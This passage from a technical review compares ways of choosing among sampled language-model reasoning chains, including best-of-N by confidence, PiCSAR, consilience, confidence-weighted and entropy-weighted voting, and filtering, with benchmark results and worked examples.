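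A larger sample is more likely to contain such a chain, and a single one can make best-of-N choose the wrong answer. Kang and colleagues found that perplexity could pick out better responses in small samples but failed to separate correct from incorrect ones across the full set of 64. Loops can't be the whole explanation, however, because perplexity still fell behind in the LiveBench-Math comparison, where the researchers had already removed the chains without a readable answer.

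Leang and colleagues found a similar decline with the same Llama model. When they selected the chain whose reasoning had the highest average log-probability, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 50.67% with 6 chains to 47.13% with 32. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 especially hard GPQA questions, it fell from 22.05% to 18.35%, both below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four options.

### Programs, where no vote is possible

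Best-of-N is more clearly useful in programming, where a majority vote has no matching answers to count. Kang and colleagues compared self-certainty with universal self-consistency on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest problems. In universal self-consistency, the model reads all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest.

Self-certainty beat greedy decoding with both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and its accuracy rose with the number of samples. Universal self-consistency did worse than greedy decoding with the small Llama model. With the larger Qwen model, it beat greedy decoding but not self-certainty. Kang and colleagues suggest that the small model was too weak to identify which programs agreed. In one of their examples, the Llama model selected a program as the most consistent without giving a reason.

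Even so, self-certainty's accuracy with Llama on LiveCodeBench was far below that of a perfect selector, which returns a correct program whenever the sample contains one.

### PiCSAR: scoring the reasoning and the answer together

A chain may contain hundreds of tokens of reasoning and only a few tokens of answer, so an average over the whole chain hardly registers how sure the model is of the answer itself. PiCSAR, the method of Leang and colleagues, gives the answer a term of its own:

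Score(r, y) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | a, r, x).

The first term, called reasoning confidence, is the sum of the log-probabilities of the reasoning tokens. To get the second term, called answer confidence, a program extracts the final answer y, follows the reasoning with an instruction a that asks for the final answer, and computes the log-probability of y as the continuation. Without the instruction, the model could continue the text in many ways, and the probabilities of different answers wouldn't be comparable. If a chain contains no answer, the program sets the second term to −10, a low value. It returns the answer of the highest-scoring chain.

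Reasoning confidence is much larger in magnitude than answer confidence. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, reasoning confidence averaged −45.8 for correct samples and −67.4 for incorrect ones, while answer confidence averaged −4.2 and −5.8. The reasoning term therefore usually decides the ranking, and answer confidence matters mainly when two chains have similar reasoning totals.

Leang and colleagues tested PiCSAR with six chains per question on three models that reason at length, and averaged the results over three runs. PiCSAR beat the majority vote in 19 of 21 comparisons. The table shows some of their results, including one of the two exceptions. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high-school students.

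| Model and benchmark | Pass@1 | Majority vote | PiCSAR | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, AIME 2024 | 37.96% | 38.89% | 47.78% | 66.67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 49.44% | 47.78% | 61.11% | 72.22% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 75.37% | 77.23% | 81.33% | 87.78% |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 80.44% | 80.40% | 80.60% | 84.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 87.29% | 89.50% | 88.18% | 96.79% |

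The largest gains are on AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, so a gain of 13 points means four more problems solved. On the larger benchmarks the differences are mostly a few points or less.

The comparison with voting deserves some caution because voting did unusually poorly in these experiments. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500, a vote among six chains reached 46.33%, below the roughly 50% from greedy decoding, and a vote among 32 reached 50.13%. PiCSAR reached 53.33% with six chains. In Kang and colleagues' tests on the full MATH benchmark, a vote among eight chains from the same model raised accuracy by more than nine points over a single readable chain. With Gemma-2-9B on GPQA-Diamond, Leang and colleagues' vote among 32 chains was right 23.91% of the time, slightly less than random guessing. Their sampler kept only tokens within the top 60% of the probability, which makes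 the chains more alike and may have reduced the benefit of voting.

The reasoning term is a plain sum of log-probabilities, which favors short chains, and much of PiCSAR's advantage may come from this. In the Llama experiment, the highest-ranked of the six chains averaged 16 sentences and was right 53.3% of the time, while the lowest-ranked averaged 65 sentences and was right 44.2% of the time. Leang and colleagues also tested the parts of the score separately. On MATH-500, the reasoning term alone reached 53.07%, almost the same as the full score, and the answer term alone reached 49.27%. Dividing the reasoning term by the length gave 51.53%. On AIME 2024 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this length-normalized version still scored 57.78%, ten points above the vote, so favoring short chains can't explain the whole gain there.

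Leang and colleagues also divided the Llama samples on MATH-500 into four groups by whether each term was above or below its median. Accuracy was 71.7% when both terms were high and 31.6% when both were low. These groups mix easy and hard questions, so the figures are little help in choosing among several chains for one question.

A different model can compute the answer term. Accuracy stayed about the same when smaller models computed it for chains written by Llama-3.1-70B, so a developer could save money by using a large model only for the reasoning. But the answer term contributes little to most rankings, so this test doesn't show that small models judge answers well.

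### When wrong chains are more confident than right ones

The main objection to best-of-N by confidence is that it can fail on hard problems, where selection matters most. In *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 programs per problem from the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on the newest LiveCodeBench problems. They scored each program by its mean token confidence, using the five most likely tokens at each position. Across all problems, correct programs had higher confidence on average. But on problems that the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs had higher confidence, averaging 9.03 compared with 8.79 for correct programs.

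These averages pool many problems, so some of the difference could come from the problems themselves. The reversal was also slight. The AUROC on the hard problems was 0.47 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.50), and for Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct it was 0.50. Mean confidence on hard problems was therefore closer to useless than to a reliable sign of error.

With a useless score, best-of-N would be about as good as picking a chain at random. Best-of-N does worse than random when the scores of wrong chains are more spread out, as Kong and colleagues found on the hard problems. Suppose the scores of right and wrong chains are normally distributed with the same average, but the standard deviation is 1 for right chains and 1.5 for wrong ones. About 16% of right chains and 25% of wrong ones score more than 1 point above the average, so a wrong chain is 1.6 times as likely to score that high. More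 than 3 points above the average, the shares are 0.13% and 2.3%, and a wrong chain is 17 times as likely. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring chain, and the top score tends to rise with the number of samples, so larger samples favor wrong chains more.

The eight-chain example shows the same effect. A program that draws one of the eight chains at random gets the correct answer, B, 38% of the time. If it draws three and keeps the most confident, it gets B 55% of the time, because a correct chain usually beats the four chains that answered A. With five chains, the rate falls back to 38%, since the sample is more likely to include the chain that answered C. With all eight, the program never gets B. Kong and colleagues observed this pattern with GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench, where accuracy first rose with the number of samples, then fell sharply as it grew toward 128.

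The losses also occurred outside programming. On HMMT, a difficult mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B solved 76.5% of the problems with a single chain and 68.0% when the chain with the highest mean confidence was selected from 64. Kong and colleagues call this baseline "self-certainty", but it is mean token confidence rather than the full-vocabulary measure. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict the steady gains that Kang and colleagues found using the full-vocabulary measure on older models.

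### Rewarding confidence that rises

Kong and colleagues suggest that high confidence means different things at different points in a chain. Near the end, it indicates that the reasoning has narrowed the possibilities to one answer. Near the start of a hard problem, it may mean that the model has committed to one approach without considering others. They call the pattern they look for consilience, a term for the agreement of independent lines of evidence, and score it as

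S = C(final) − α · C(initial).

C(initial) is the mean token confidence in a window near the start of the chain, and C(final) is the mean in a window at the end. The program skips the first 5% of the tokens because all chains for a question begin similarly. In the standard settings, each window covers 20% of the chain and α is 3. Another version uses windows of 2,048 tokens. Kong and colleagues recommend scoring only the reasoning, not the final write-up, because confidence in the write-up is high whether or not the reasoning was sound.

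Suppose one chain starts with a confidence of 9 and ends at 10, while another starts at 7 and ends at 9. The first has the higher mean, but the second has the higher consilience score and wins. With α = 3, the scores are 10 − 27 = −17 and 9 − 21 = −12. Lowering initial confidence by one point raises the score as much as raising final confidence by three, so the score depends heavily on how uncertain the model was at the start.

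One LiveCodeBench problem is to find the longest downward path without repeated values in a tree. Only 4 of 128 programs from Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct solved it. When generating the program with the highest mean confidence, the model immediately chose to stop searching whenever a value repeated, so the program missed valid paths that began further down. Consilience picked a correct program, for which the model had spent its first 2,048 tokens working out where a valid path could start.

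The table gives results for 64 samples. Each score covers only the reasoning, except in the last row, where the written answer is a single letter and the score covers the whole response. The voting results come from a separate test by the same researchers.

| Benchmark and model | Pass@1 | Mean confidence | Consilience, 20% windows | Consilience, 2,048-token windows | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
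| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 65.7% | 64.5% | 69.7% | 67.8% | not possible |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B | 80.2% | 79.0% | 81.1% | 80.7% | not possible |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.8% | 54.9% | 54.0% | 57.1% | not possible |
| LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Next-80B | 55.3% | 53.2% | 58.7% | 60.4% | not possible |
| HMMT, GPT-OSS-20B | 76.5% | 68.0% | 78.0% | 80.7% | 92.7% |
| HMMT, Qwen3-Next-80B | 52.6% | 45.3% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 57.0% |
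| GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS-20B | 71.8% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 73.8% | 90.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-Next-80B | 60.5% | 57.8% | 65.2% | 58.1% | 68.0% |

Where answers can be matched, the majority vote beat every version of consilience, by as much as 16 points for GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA-Diamond. Consilience is therefore useful mainly for programs and other outputs that can't be voted on. On LiveCodeBench, the better of its two versions beat pass@1 by one point (GPT-OSS-20B) to nine points (the DeepSeek model). An early test on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, suggests that a large sample isn't always necessary. With eight samples from GPT-OSS-20B, consilience raised accuracy from 25.9% to 30.1%. Having the model check its own answers reached 30.4% but took 59 minutes, compared with 36 for consilience.

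Kong and colleagues write that consilience consistently beats both pass@1 and the other confidence scores, but their tables contain several exceptions. When they scored GPT-OSS-120B's whole response instead of only its reasoning, accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell to 62.2% with 20% windows and 64.6% with 2,048-token windows, both below pass@1. For Qwen on HMMT, three of the four versions they tried were worse than pass@1. For the DeepSeek model on LiveCodeBench, ordinary mean confidence scored seven points higher than pass@1 and beat consilience with 20% windows. They also chose their standard settings using Qwen on LiveCodeBench, so the Qwen result there isn't an independent test.

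On the hard LiveCodeBench problems, the AUROC of consilience was 0.61 for Qwen and 0.62 for GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for mean confidence. Despite this improvement, consilience still ranks a wrong chain above a right one in almost two of every five pairs. Because these figures pool different problems, Kong and colleagues also compared right and wrong chains within each hard problem, and found that confidence rose slightly more in the right ones. The difference was 0.077 for both models on LiveCodeBench, with 95% confidence intervals that just excluded zero. On GPQA-Diamond and HMMT the intervals included zero, and the HMMT test had only seven problems.

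Kong and colleagues also divided the LiveCodeBench problems into three equal groups by pass@1.

| Model and score | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, mean confidence | 99.9% | 58.1% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, consilience | 99.9% | 70.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, mean confidence | 100.0% | 74.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, consilience | 99.1% | 88.6% | 17.2% |

The gain was largest on problems of medium difficulty, at 12 to 14 points. On the hardest third it was about four points, and most of the selected programs were still wrong.

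The method also worked inside a software agent, a program that lets a model edit code over many steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, Kong and colleagues sampled 32 candidates whenever the agent was about to make a large edit and used consilience to choose one. The share of solved issues rose from 23.0% to 26.9% with GPT-OSS-120B and from 65.3% to 67.3% with Qwen3-Coder-Next. The Qwen run took 18 hours instead of 8.

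Other evidence suggests that early confidence can be a good sign. Kong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Otth and colleagues, who improved mathematical reasoning by choosing chains with highly confident openings. Kong and colleagues attribute the conflict to problem difficulty, because a model that commits early is usually right on easy problems but has often overlooked something on hard ones. Their own results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it. Almost every chain was correct on the easy third of LiveCodeBench, so neither penalizing nor rewarding early confidence could have changed accuracy much there.

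If the explanation is right, early confidence can be evidence for or against a chain, depending on how hard the problem is for the model. A user can't measure that difficulty directly without an answer key, and may not be able to infer it from the samples. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that neither agreement among the chains nor token entropy could identify the science problems on which voting made small models less accurate.

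## Weighting votes by confidence

A weighted vote adds up the weights of the chains that give each answer and returns the answer with the largest total, so both the number of chains and their confidence count. In the example of eight chains, the raw confidence scores add up to 42 for B, 38 for A and 16 for C. Weighting each vote by its score therefore returns the correct answer, B, while both of the simpler rules return a wrong one.

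### When weights change the result

Suppose n(B) chains give the correct answer and have an average weight of w(B), while n(A) chains give a more common wrong answer and have an average weight of w(A). The correct answer overtakes the wrong one when n(B) · w(B) is larger than n(A) · w(A), or equivalently when

w(B) / w(A) > n(A) / n(B).

In the example, A leads B by four votes to three, so B overtakes A only if its chains have an average weight more than 1.33 times that of A's chains. B's chains average 14 and A's average 9.5, a ratio of 1.47, so B overtakes A. The correct answer must also beat every other wrong answer in the same way.

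Real confidence scores often differ much less. In Kang and colleagues' question about the price of 16 glasses, the correct chain had a self-certainty of 17.81 and the wrong one 17.13, a ratio of 1.04. Weights in that ratio could overturn a vote of 27 to 26, but not one of 26 to 25. The ratio also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 to all eight scores in the example leaves the differences between chains unchanged, but the totals become 438 for A and 342 for B, so A wins. The formula for turning scores into weights can therefore decide the result.

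*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weight for the idealized case where a question has two possible answers, the voters err independently, and each voter's accuracy p is known. The weight is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A voter who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of 0, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, so one 90% voter outweighs five 60% voters.

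*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) points out that equally accurate voters should have equal weight, which makes the plain majority vote optimal, and gives repeated sampling from one model as an example. Chains from one model are interchangeable before anyone examines them. A confidence score can therefore improve on the majority vote only if it helps identify which chains for the same question are more likely to be right, an ability called within-question discrimination.

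The condition for a changed vote also appears in a theorem by Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. Their method needs no token probabilities. A program cuts each chain after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the rest again, and gives more weight to an answer that reappears. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the second ending repeats a correct answer with probability r(C) and a wrong one with probability r(W). When the two endings disagree, each answer gets the same weight, so these cases cancel out. With enough chains, the correct answer wins if the model's pass@1 on the question is above

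r(W) / (r(C) + r(W)),

whereas a majority vote needs more than 1/2. For GPT-OSS-120B on a set of olympiad-level science problems, the average rates were 66.0% and 22.3%, which would put the threshold at 25%. This figure is only a rough guide, because the rates vary between problems and most problems have more than two possible answers.

### Turning ranks into votes

Borda voting avoids the problem of scale by using only the order of the scores. Kang and colleagues rank the N chains by self-certainty and give the chain at rank r

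(N − r + 1)^p votes.

The exponent p sets how much the ranking matters. With p = 0, every chain has one vote, so the method is a majority vote. As p grows, the top-ranked chain eventually outweighs all the others together, so the method becomes best-of-N. In the example, the chain for C ranks first, the three for B rank second to fourth, and the four for A rank last.

| p | Votes for A | Votes for B (correct) | Votes for C | Answer returned |
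|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | A |
| 0.3 | 5.14 | 5.13 | 1.87 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 18 | 8 | B |
| 5 | 1,300 | 27,708 | 32,768 | C |

The drawback of using ranks is that they ignore how far apart the scores are. Two chains ranked next to each other get the same difference in votes whether their scores are 17.81 and 17.80 or 17.81 and 12.

Kang and colleagues compared Borda voting with two simpler ways of combining self-certainty scores, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. One adds up the scores for each answer. The other returns the answer whose chains have the highest average score.

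| Rule | 8 chains | 64 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.60% | 63.40% |
| Highest average score | 46.92% | 32.94% |
| Highest total score | 59.06% | 63.51% |
| Borda voting, p = 0.5 | 59.08% | 63.71% |
| Borda voting, p = 1.2 | 58.86% | 64.10% |

With 64 chains, the best Borda vote beat the majority vote by 0.7 percentage points, or about 35 of the 5,000 questions. Choosing the answer with the highest total score gave almost the same result as the majority vote, as expected when the chains' scores are within a few percent of each other.

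Averaging did far worse, and adding more chains made it worse still. Averaging does not account for how many chains gave an answer. If 40 chains give the correct answer, their average score is close to the middle of the range, so a wrong answer from a single chain with an above-average score can beat it. A larger sample contains more such wrong answers. Averaging also did much worse than choosing the single chain with the highest self-certainty, which reached 56.70% with 64 chains. The most confident chain often has a common answer, but less confident chains with the same answer lower that answer's average.

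The gains from Borda voting were similarly small in other tests. With 64 chains, the best of the four exponents tested raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.99% to 91.07% and on CRUXEval-O from 50.42% to 51.23%. For the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accuracy on the Level 3 questions of MATH rose from 87.62% to 88.06% in a single trial.

These results use the best exponent for each benchmark, but a user has to pick the exponent in advance. An exponent of 2.0 worked best on CRUXEval-O with 64 chains, but on MATH it reduced accuracy to 60.02%, more than three points below the majority vote. The best exponent on MATH rose from 0.5 with 8 chains to 1.2 with 64. Kang and colleagues recommend searching for a good value on similar questions, or using 0.3 for up to 16 chains and 1.2 for 32 or more.

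### Confidence-informed self-consistency

Confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC), a method by Taubenfeld and colleagues, keeps the size of the differences between scores and adds a setting that controls how much those differences affect the vote. It has three steps after sampling.

First, a program extracts a confidence score c from each chain. The researchers tried the chain's length-normalized probability, the model's stated confidence on two scales (0 or 1, and 0 to 100), and P(True), the probability the model assigns to a favorable rating of its own chain.

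Second, the program turns the scores into weights with a softmax, the same function that turns logits into token probabilities:

weight of chain i = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ / T).

Third, it takes a weighted vote. The temperature T in this formula is separate from the temperature used to sample the chains. A very high T makes all the weights equal, which gives a majority vote, and a T close to 0 puts all the weight on the most confident chain. In the example of eight chains, T = 20 returns A, T = 2 returns B and T = 1 returns C.

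The ratio between two weights is exp((cᵢ − cⱼ) / T), so it depends only on the temperature T and the difference between the scores. Lowering T makes the same difference matter more. If P(True) is 0.94 for the correct chains and 0.91 for the wrong ones, the ratio of the raw scores is 1.03. With T = 0.05, the ratio of the weights is 1.82, which is enough for three correct chains to outvote four wrong ones. Taubenfeld and colleagues chose T separately for each model and type of score, using a tenth of the questions.

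They tested the method on the nine models and four benchmarks described earlier, repeatedly drawing smaller sets from the 30 chains per question and averaging the accuracy. The table shows how many chains a majority vote needed to match CISC with ten chains, averaged over all models and benchmarks. The accuracy gain is relative, so a 1.1% gain on an accuracy of 60% is 0.66 percentage points.

| Confidence score | Within-question discrimination | Chains needed by a majority vote | Chains saved | Relative accuracy gain with 10 chains |
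|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of 0 or 1 | 52.2% | 11.1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| Rating from 0 to 100 | 56.1% | 14.4 | 30% | 0.4% |
| Length-normalized probability | 59.0% | 14.6 | 31% | 0.8% |
| P(True) | 62.3% | 18.6 | 46% | 1.1% |

P(True) ranked chains best within a question and also helped the vote most. The order of the four scores is the same in every column. The rating of 0 or 1 was the best calibrated of the four but saved the fewest chains.

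The savings in chains look larger than the gains in accuracy because a majority vote improves slowly once it has a few chains. On GSM8K, weighting by P(True) reduced the number of chains needed by 53% but raised accuracy by only 0.6%. The method is therefore mainly useful for reducing computation when someone would otherwise sample, say, 20 chains.

A good part of the savings came from breaking ties. Using P(True) only to decide between answers with equal numbers of votes still saved 28% of the chains. Choosing the chain with the highest P(True) out of ten, instead of voting, was only as accurate as a majority vote with 5.4 chains.

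The temperature also mattered. With T = 1, P(True) saved 30% instead of 46%, because its values were too close together for the weights to differ much. Ratings from 0 to 100 were too far apart at that temperature. A chain rated 95 gets 148 times the weight of one rated 90, so a slight difference in rating decides the vote. With 30 chains, weighting by these ratings was 2.6% less accurate than the majority vote.

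Taubenfeld and colleagues also checked whether low confidence corresponds to flaws that people can see. Two doctoral students read 90 chains from MMLU-Pro without knowing the scores or the right answers. They found signs of poor reasoning in 67% of the low-confidence chains and 33% of the high-confidence ones. The clearest signs were a result that matched none of the options and an unfinished calculation. Chains that went back and forth between several options were about equally common in both groups.

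### Weighted votes with newer reasoning models

Althoubi tested a larger range of methods, and they failed to beat the majority vote. The tests covered seven ways of weighting votes, five benchmarks with 1,171 problems in total, and eight models, counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and off as two. Each model answered every problem eight times. After a correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model was significantly better than the majority vote. Without the correction, five were, which is fewer than the 14 that chance alone would produce.

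Weighted and majority votes chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could have raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

This result is compatible with the small gains from CISC. A benchmark with 90 problems can't reliably show an improvement of 1%, while Taubenfeld and colleagues combined about 150,000 pairs of model and question. The choice of model also matters. Weights could turn a wrong vote into a right one on problems where fewer than half of the chains are correct, and the average share of such problems fell from 36.9% to 13.6% when Althoubi switched on reasoning in Qwen3. Weighted voting therefore has fewer wrong votes to correct when the model is stronger.

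In Qwen3-8B, answers with a higher log-probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but less likely to be correct with reasoning on. A combination of six scores, fitted on MATH-500, brought no improvement on the other four benchmarks.

Iwase and colleagues found similar problems with five reasoning models on three mathematics competitions and the science olympiad set. They measured AUROC within each problem, where 0.5 is chance. Self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.66 for GPT-OSS-120B but only 0.32 to 0.41 for Ministral3-14B. Token confidence at the end of the chain had an AUROC of 0.35 to 0.42 for Ministral3-14B. That model tended to have higher confidence in its wrong chains than in its correct ones, so weighting votes by confidence would usually strengthen the wrong answers. P(True) did well for Nemotron2-9B, at 0.62 to 0.72, but was slightly below chance for Ministral3-14B.

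Prefix consistency had an AUROC above 0.5 in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the highest AUROC in 15 of them. Votes weighted by it typically reached the final accuracy of a majority vote with 4.6 times fewer tokens, counting those for the rewritten endings. It may do better because it tests whether the model arrives at the same answer again, while the other scores measure how sure the model was the first time.

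Training can also affect how useful a model's confidence is. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), two training methods produced nearly the same pass@1, but confidence-weighted voting gained consistently more with the method that also trained the model's confidence.

### Estimation error and model error

A vote can be wrong because the sample was unlucky or because the model favors a wrong answer. Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, separate these two causes. Let p be the probability that the model gives a certain answer, p̂ the estimate of p from a sample of chains, and c a number that is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. If the estimate is right on average, its expected squared distance from c is

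E[(p̂ − c)²] = E[(p̂ − p)²] + (p − c)².

The first term on the right is the estimation error, which comes from having only a limited sample. The second is the model error, which stays the same however many chains the program draws.

A majority vote estimates p by the share of chains that give the answer, so its estimation error is p(1 − p)/n for n chains. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4, this error is 0.03 with 8 chains and about 0.004 with 64. The model error is 0.36 in both cases. With enough chains, the correct answer still wins the vote despite this model error if every other answer is less probable.

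Zhou and colleagues try to reduce the estimation error faster by using the probabilities of the chains. For each answer, they add up the probabilities of the distinct sampled chains that end in it, instead of counting chains. Suppose exactly ten chains lead to an answer, each with a probability of 0.04, for a total of 0.4. Counting only approximates this total, whereas adding the probabilities gives exactly 0.4 once each of the ten chains has appeared. After 64 draws, only about 7% of the total is missing on average. The missing part shrinks exponentially with the number of draws, n, while the estimation error of a count shrinks only in proportion to 1/n.

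The advantage disappears when very many chains lead to the same answer. With a million equally probable chains instead of ten, 99.997% of the total would still be missing after 64 draws. Long chains of reasoning almost never repeat word for word, so they are much closer to the million-chain case. Zhou and colleagues show that the fast convergence also fails for answers with very low probability, and their full method discards improbable chains before the vote.

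The tests used InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, with 64 chains on MATH and 128 on the other benchmarks. The last column shows how many fewer chains the full method needed to match majority voting's best result.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Full method | Chains saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 50.57% | 51.95% | 50% |
| MathOdyssey | 28.25% | 31.62% | 71% |
| OlympiadBench | 11.07% | 11.14% | 50% |
| AIME, 1983–2024 | 9.40% | 9.74% | 63% |

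Adding up probabilities without discarding any chains halved the number of chains needed on MATH but did not reduce it on MathOdyssey or OlympiadBench. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from discarding chains. With another model, DeepSeekMath-RL-7B, the full method scored 53.37% on MATH and the majority vote scored 53.33%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

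### Inverse-entropy voting

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) weights each chain's vote by 1/H, where H is the chain's average token entropy. If two chains have entropies of 0.2 and 0.3, the first counts 1.5 times as much as the second. To avoid dividing by zero, the program replaces any entropy below 10⁻¹⁰ with 10⁻¹⁰.

Most of the experiments used sequential chains, in which the model sees its previous attempt and tries to improve it. Across 30 combinations of model, benchmark and number of chains, inverse-entropy voting was more accurate than the majority vote in 17, equally accurate in 12 and less accurate in one. Some of this gain may come from favoring later attempts, which have had more chances for correction. A rule that gave later attempts more weight without using entropy was as accurate as inverse-entropy voting in 17 of the 30 combinations.

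Inverse-entropy voting beat the majority vote in all six comparisons that used independently sampled chains, with six chains per question. In each of the four AIME comparisons, it solved one more problem out of 30. On the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, it raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 67.7% to 68.2% (one more question) and Kimi-K2's from 72.2% to 73.7% (three more).

Sharma and Chopra then replaced the average entropy of each chain with its median, maximum or minimum. In all six settings, the four versions had identical accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, scored 74.2% on GPQA-Diamond with each. Accuracy was also identical when they computed entropy from the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most likely tokens. They conclude that the method is robust and that the exact formula matters little.

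The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that entropy measures the quality of the reasoning. The four versions measure very different things. The maximum reflects the most uncertain token, and the minimum reflects the most predictable one. Almost every chain of hundreds of tokens contains some token that the model could predict with near certainty, so the minimum provides little information about the whole chain. If the four versions carried different information about correctness, some should have selected better answers than others.

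One possible explanation is that the weights mattered on very few questions. With six chains, a wrong answer that leads by three votes to two loses its lead only if the correct answer's chains have, on average, more than 1.5 times the weight of the wrong answer's chains. Smaller differences can only break ties, and the four versions may have broken most ties the same way. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from entropy being robust. Comparing the method with random weights, which also break ties, would show how much of the gain depends on entropy.

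### Entropy weights in a mathematics competition

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, used a similar weight in AIMO 3, a competition in which programs solve 50 olympiad-level problems within five hours on a single graphics processor. The system sampled eight chains per problem from GPT-OSS-120B, which could also run Python code, and gave each chain the weight

1 + 1 / (entropy + 0.1).

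The added constants keep the weight between 1 and 11. An entropy of 0.1 gives a weight of 6, and 0.3 gives 3.5. To save time, the system stopped as soon as four chains agreed on an answer larger than 1. Three chains with another answer could still win the vote, but only if their average weight was more than a third higher than that of the four.

Over 21 runs, the system solved 39.3 problems on average, with a low of 34 and a high of 42. The competition's organizers estimated the same model's coverage at about 45.5 problems with 20 chains and 49 with 100. Nitarach compares the best run with the 20-chain estimate and attributes the shortfall of 3.5 problems to selection, meaning the correct answer was in the sample but lost the vote. The best run was partly lucky, however, and the average shortfall is about six problems. Part of that shortfall arises because the system drew only 8 chains rather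 than 20.

Nitarach measured how a complete system with entropy weights performed but never ran GPT-OSS-120B with a plain majority vote for comparison, so the study doesn't show how much the weights contributed. The only separate test of entropy weights used another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which solved eight of ten practice problems both with and without them.

Nitarach also examined whether the chains make the same mistakes. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, then N chains are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so with a correlation of 0.3, eight chains are equivalent to 2.6. Nitarach reports a negative correlation on all 19 problems where it could be calculated, and concludes that the errors are already independent enough. But the correlation calculation takes both the accuracy and the agreement from the same count of correct chains on a single problem, so with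 N chains it gives −1/(N − 1) whatever the count. The reported values of −0.5 for three chains and −0.143 for eight match this formula, so they are not evidence that the errors are independent.

### When the chains agree on a wrong answer

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, published in July 2026, suggests that shared errors are common on hard questions. For this audit, 53 participants in a university course each ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA and AIME questions, with 50 chains per question and 265,000 in total. The table shows how often the majority answer on GPQA was wrong when at least 80% of the chains agreed on it.

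| Model | Share of results with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model's answers agreed with one another most often, but its high-agreement answers were wrong almost as often as the smallest model's. These models aren't trained to reason at length, and the participants wrote their own prompts, so the exact rates may differ for other systems. A smaller check with newer Anthropic models, using ten chains for each of 48 GPQA questions, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The corresponding error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%.

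Adding another company's model to the vote may not fix this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both answered 15 of their 46 shared questions incorrectly, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those 15 (67%, compared with about 31% expected by chance). On six of the 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models answered incorrectly, although some of these questions may have a faulty answer key.

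A vote is less trustworthy when the chains share errors. If a question has two possible answers and each of eight independent chains is right with probability 0.6, the odds that a unanimous answer is right are about 26 to 1. If all eight chains repeat the same reasoning, the odds are 1.5 to 1, the same as for a single chain.

Weighting can do little when most chains agree on a wrong answer. If 40 of 50 chains give the same wrong answer and the other ten are correct, the correct chains need, on average, more than four times the weight of the wrong ones to win. If 49 chains agree on the wrong answer, the one correct chain needs more than 49 times their average weight. A rule that produced such extreme weights would also let the most confident chain determine the answer to many other questions. If all 50 chains are wrong, the correct answer has no votes, so no weighting can select it.

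## Discarding and stopping chains that lose confidence

A weighted vote counts every chain, including those with the lowest scores. A stricter rule discards low-scoring chains before the vote, and another saves computation by stopping each chain as soon as its confidence drops. Fu and colleagues use both rules in DeepConf (Deep Think with Confidence), which they released in August 2025 and which later appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

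In the example of eight chains, the four highest scores are 16 for C and 15, 14 and 13 for B. If the filter keeps these four, even an unweighted vote returns the correct answer, B, by three votes to one. If it keeps only the top chain, the result is C, as with best-of-N. The result therefore depends on how many chains the filter keeps.

### Why discarding changes more votes than weighting

Scores that differ by only a few percent rarely change the result of a weighted vote, but a filter can discard a chain over an even smaller difference because it only checks whether the score is above a cut-off.

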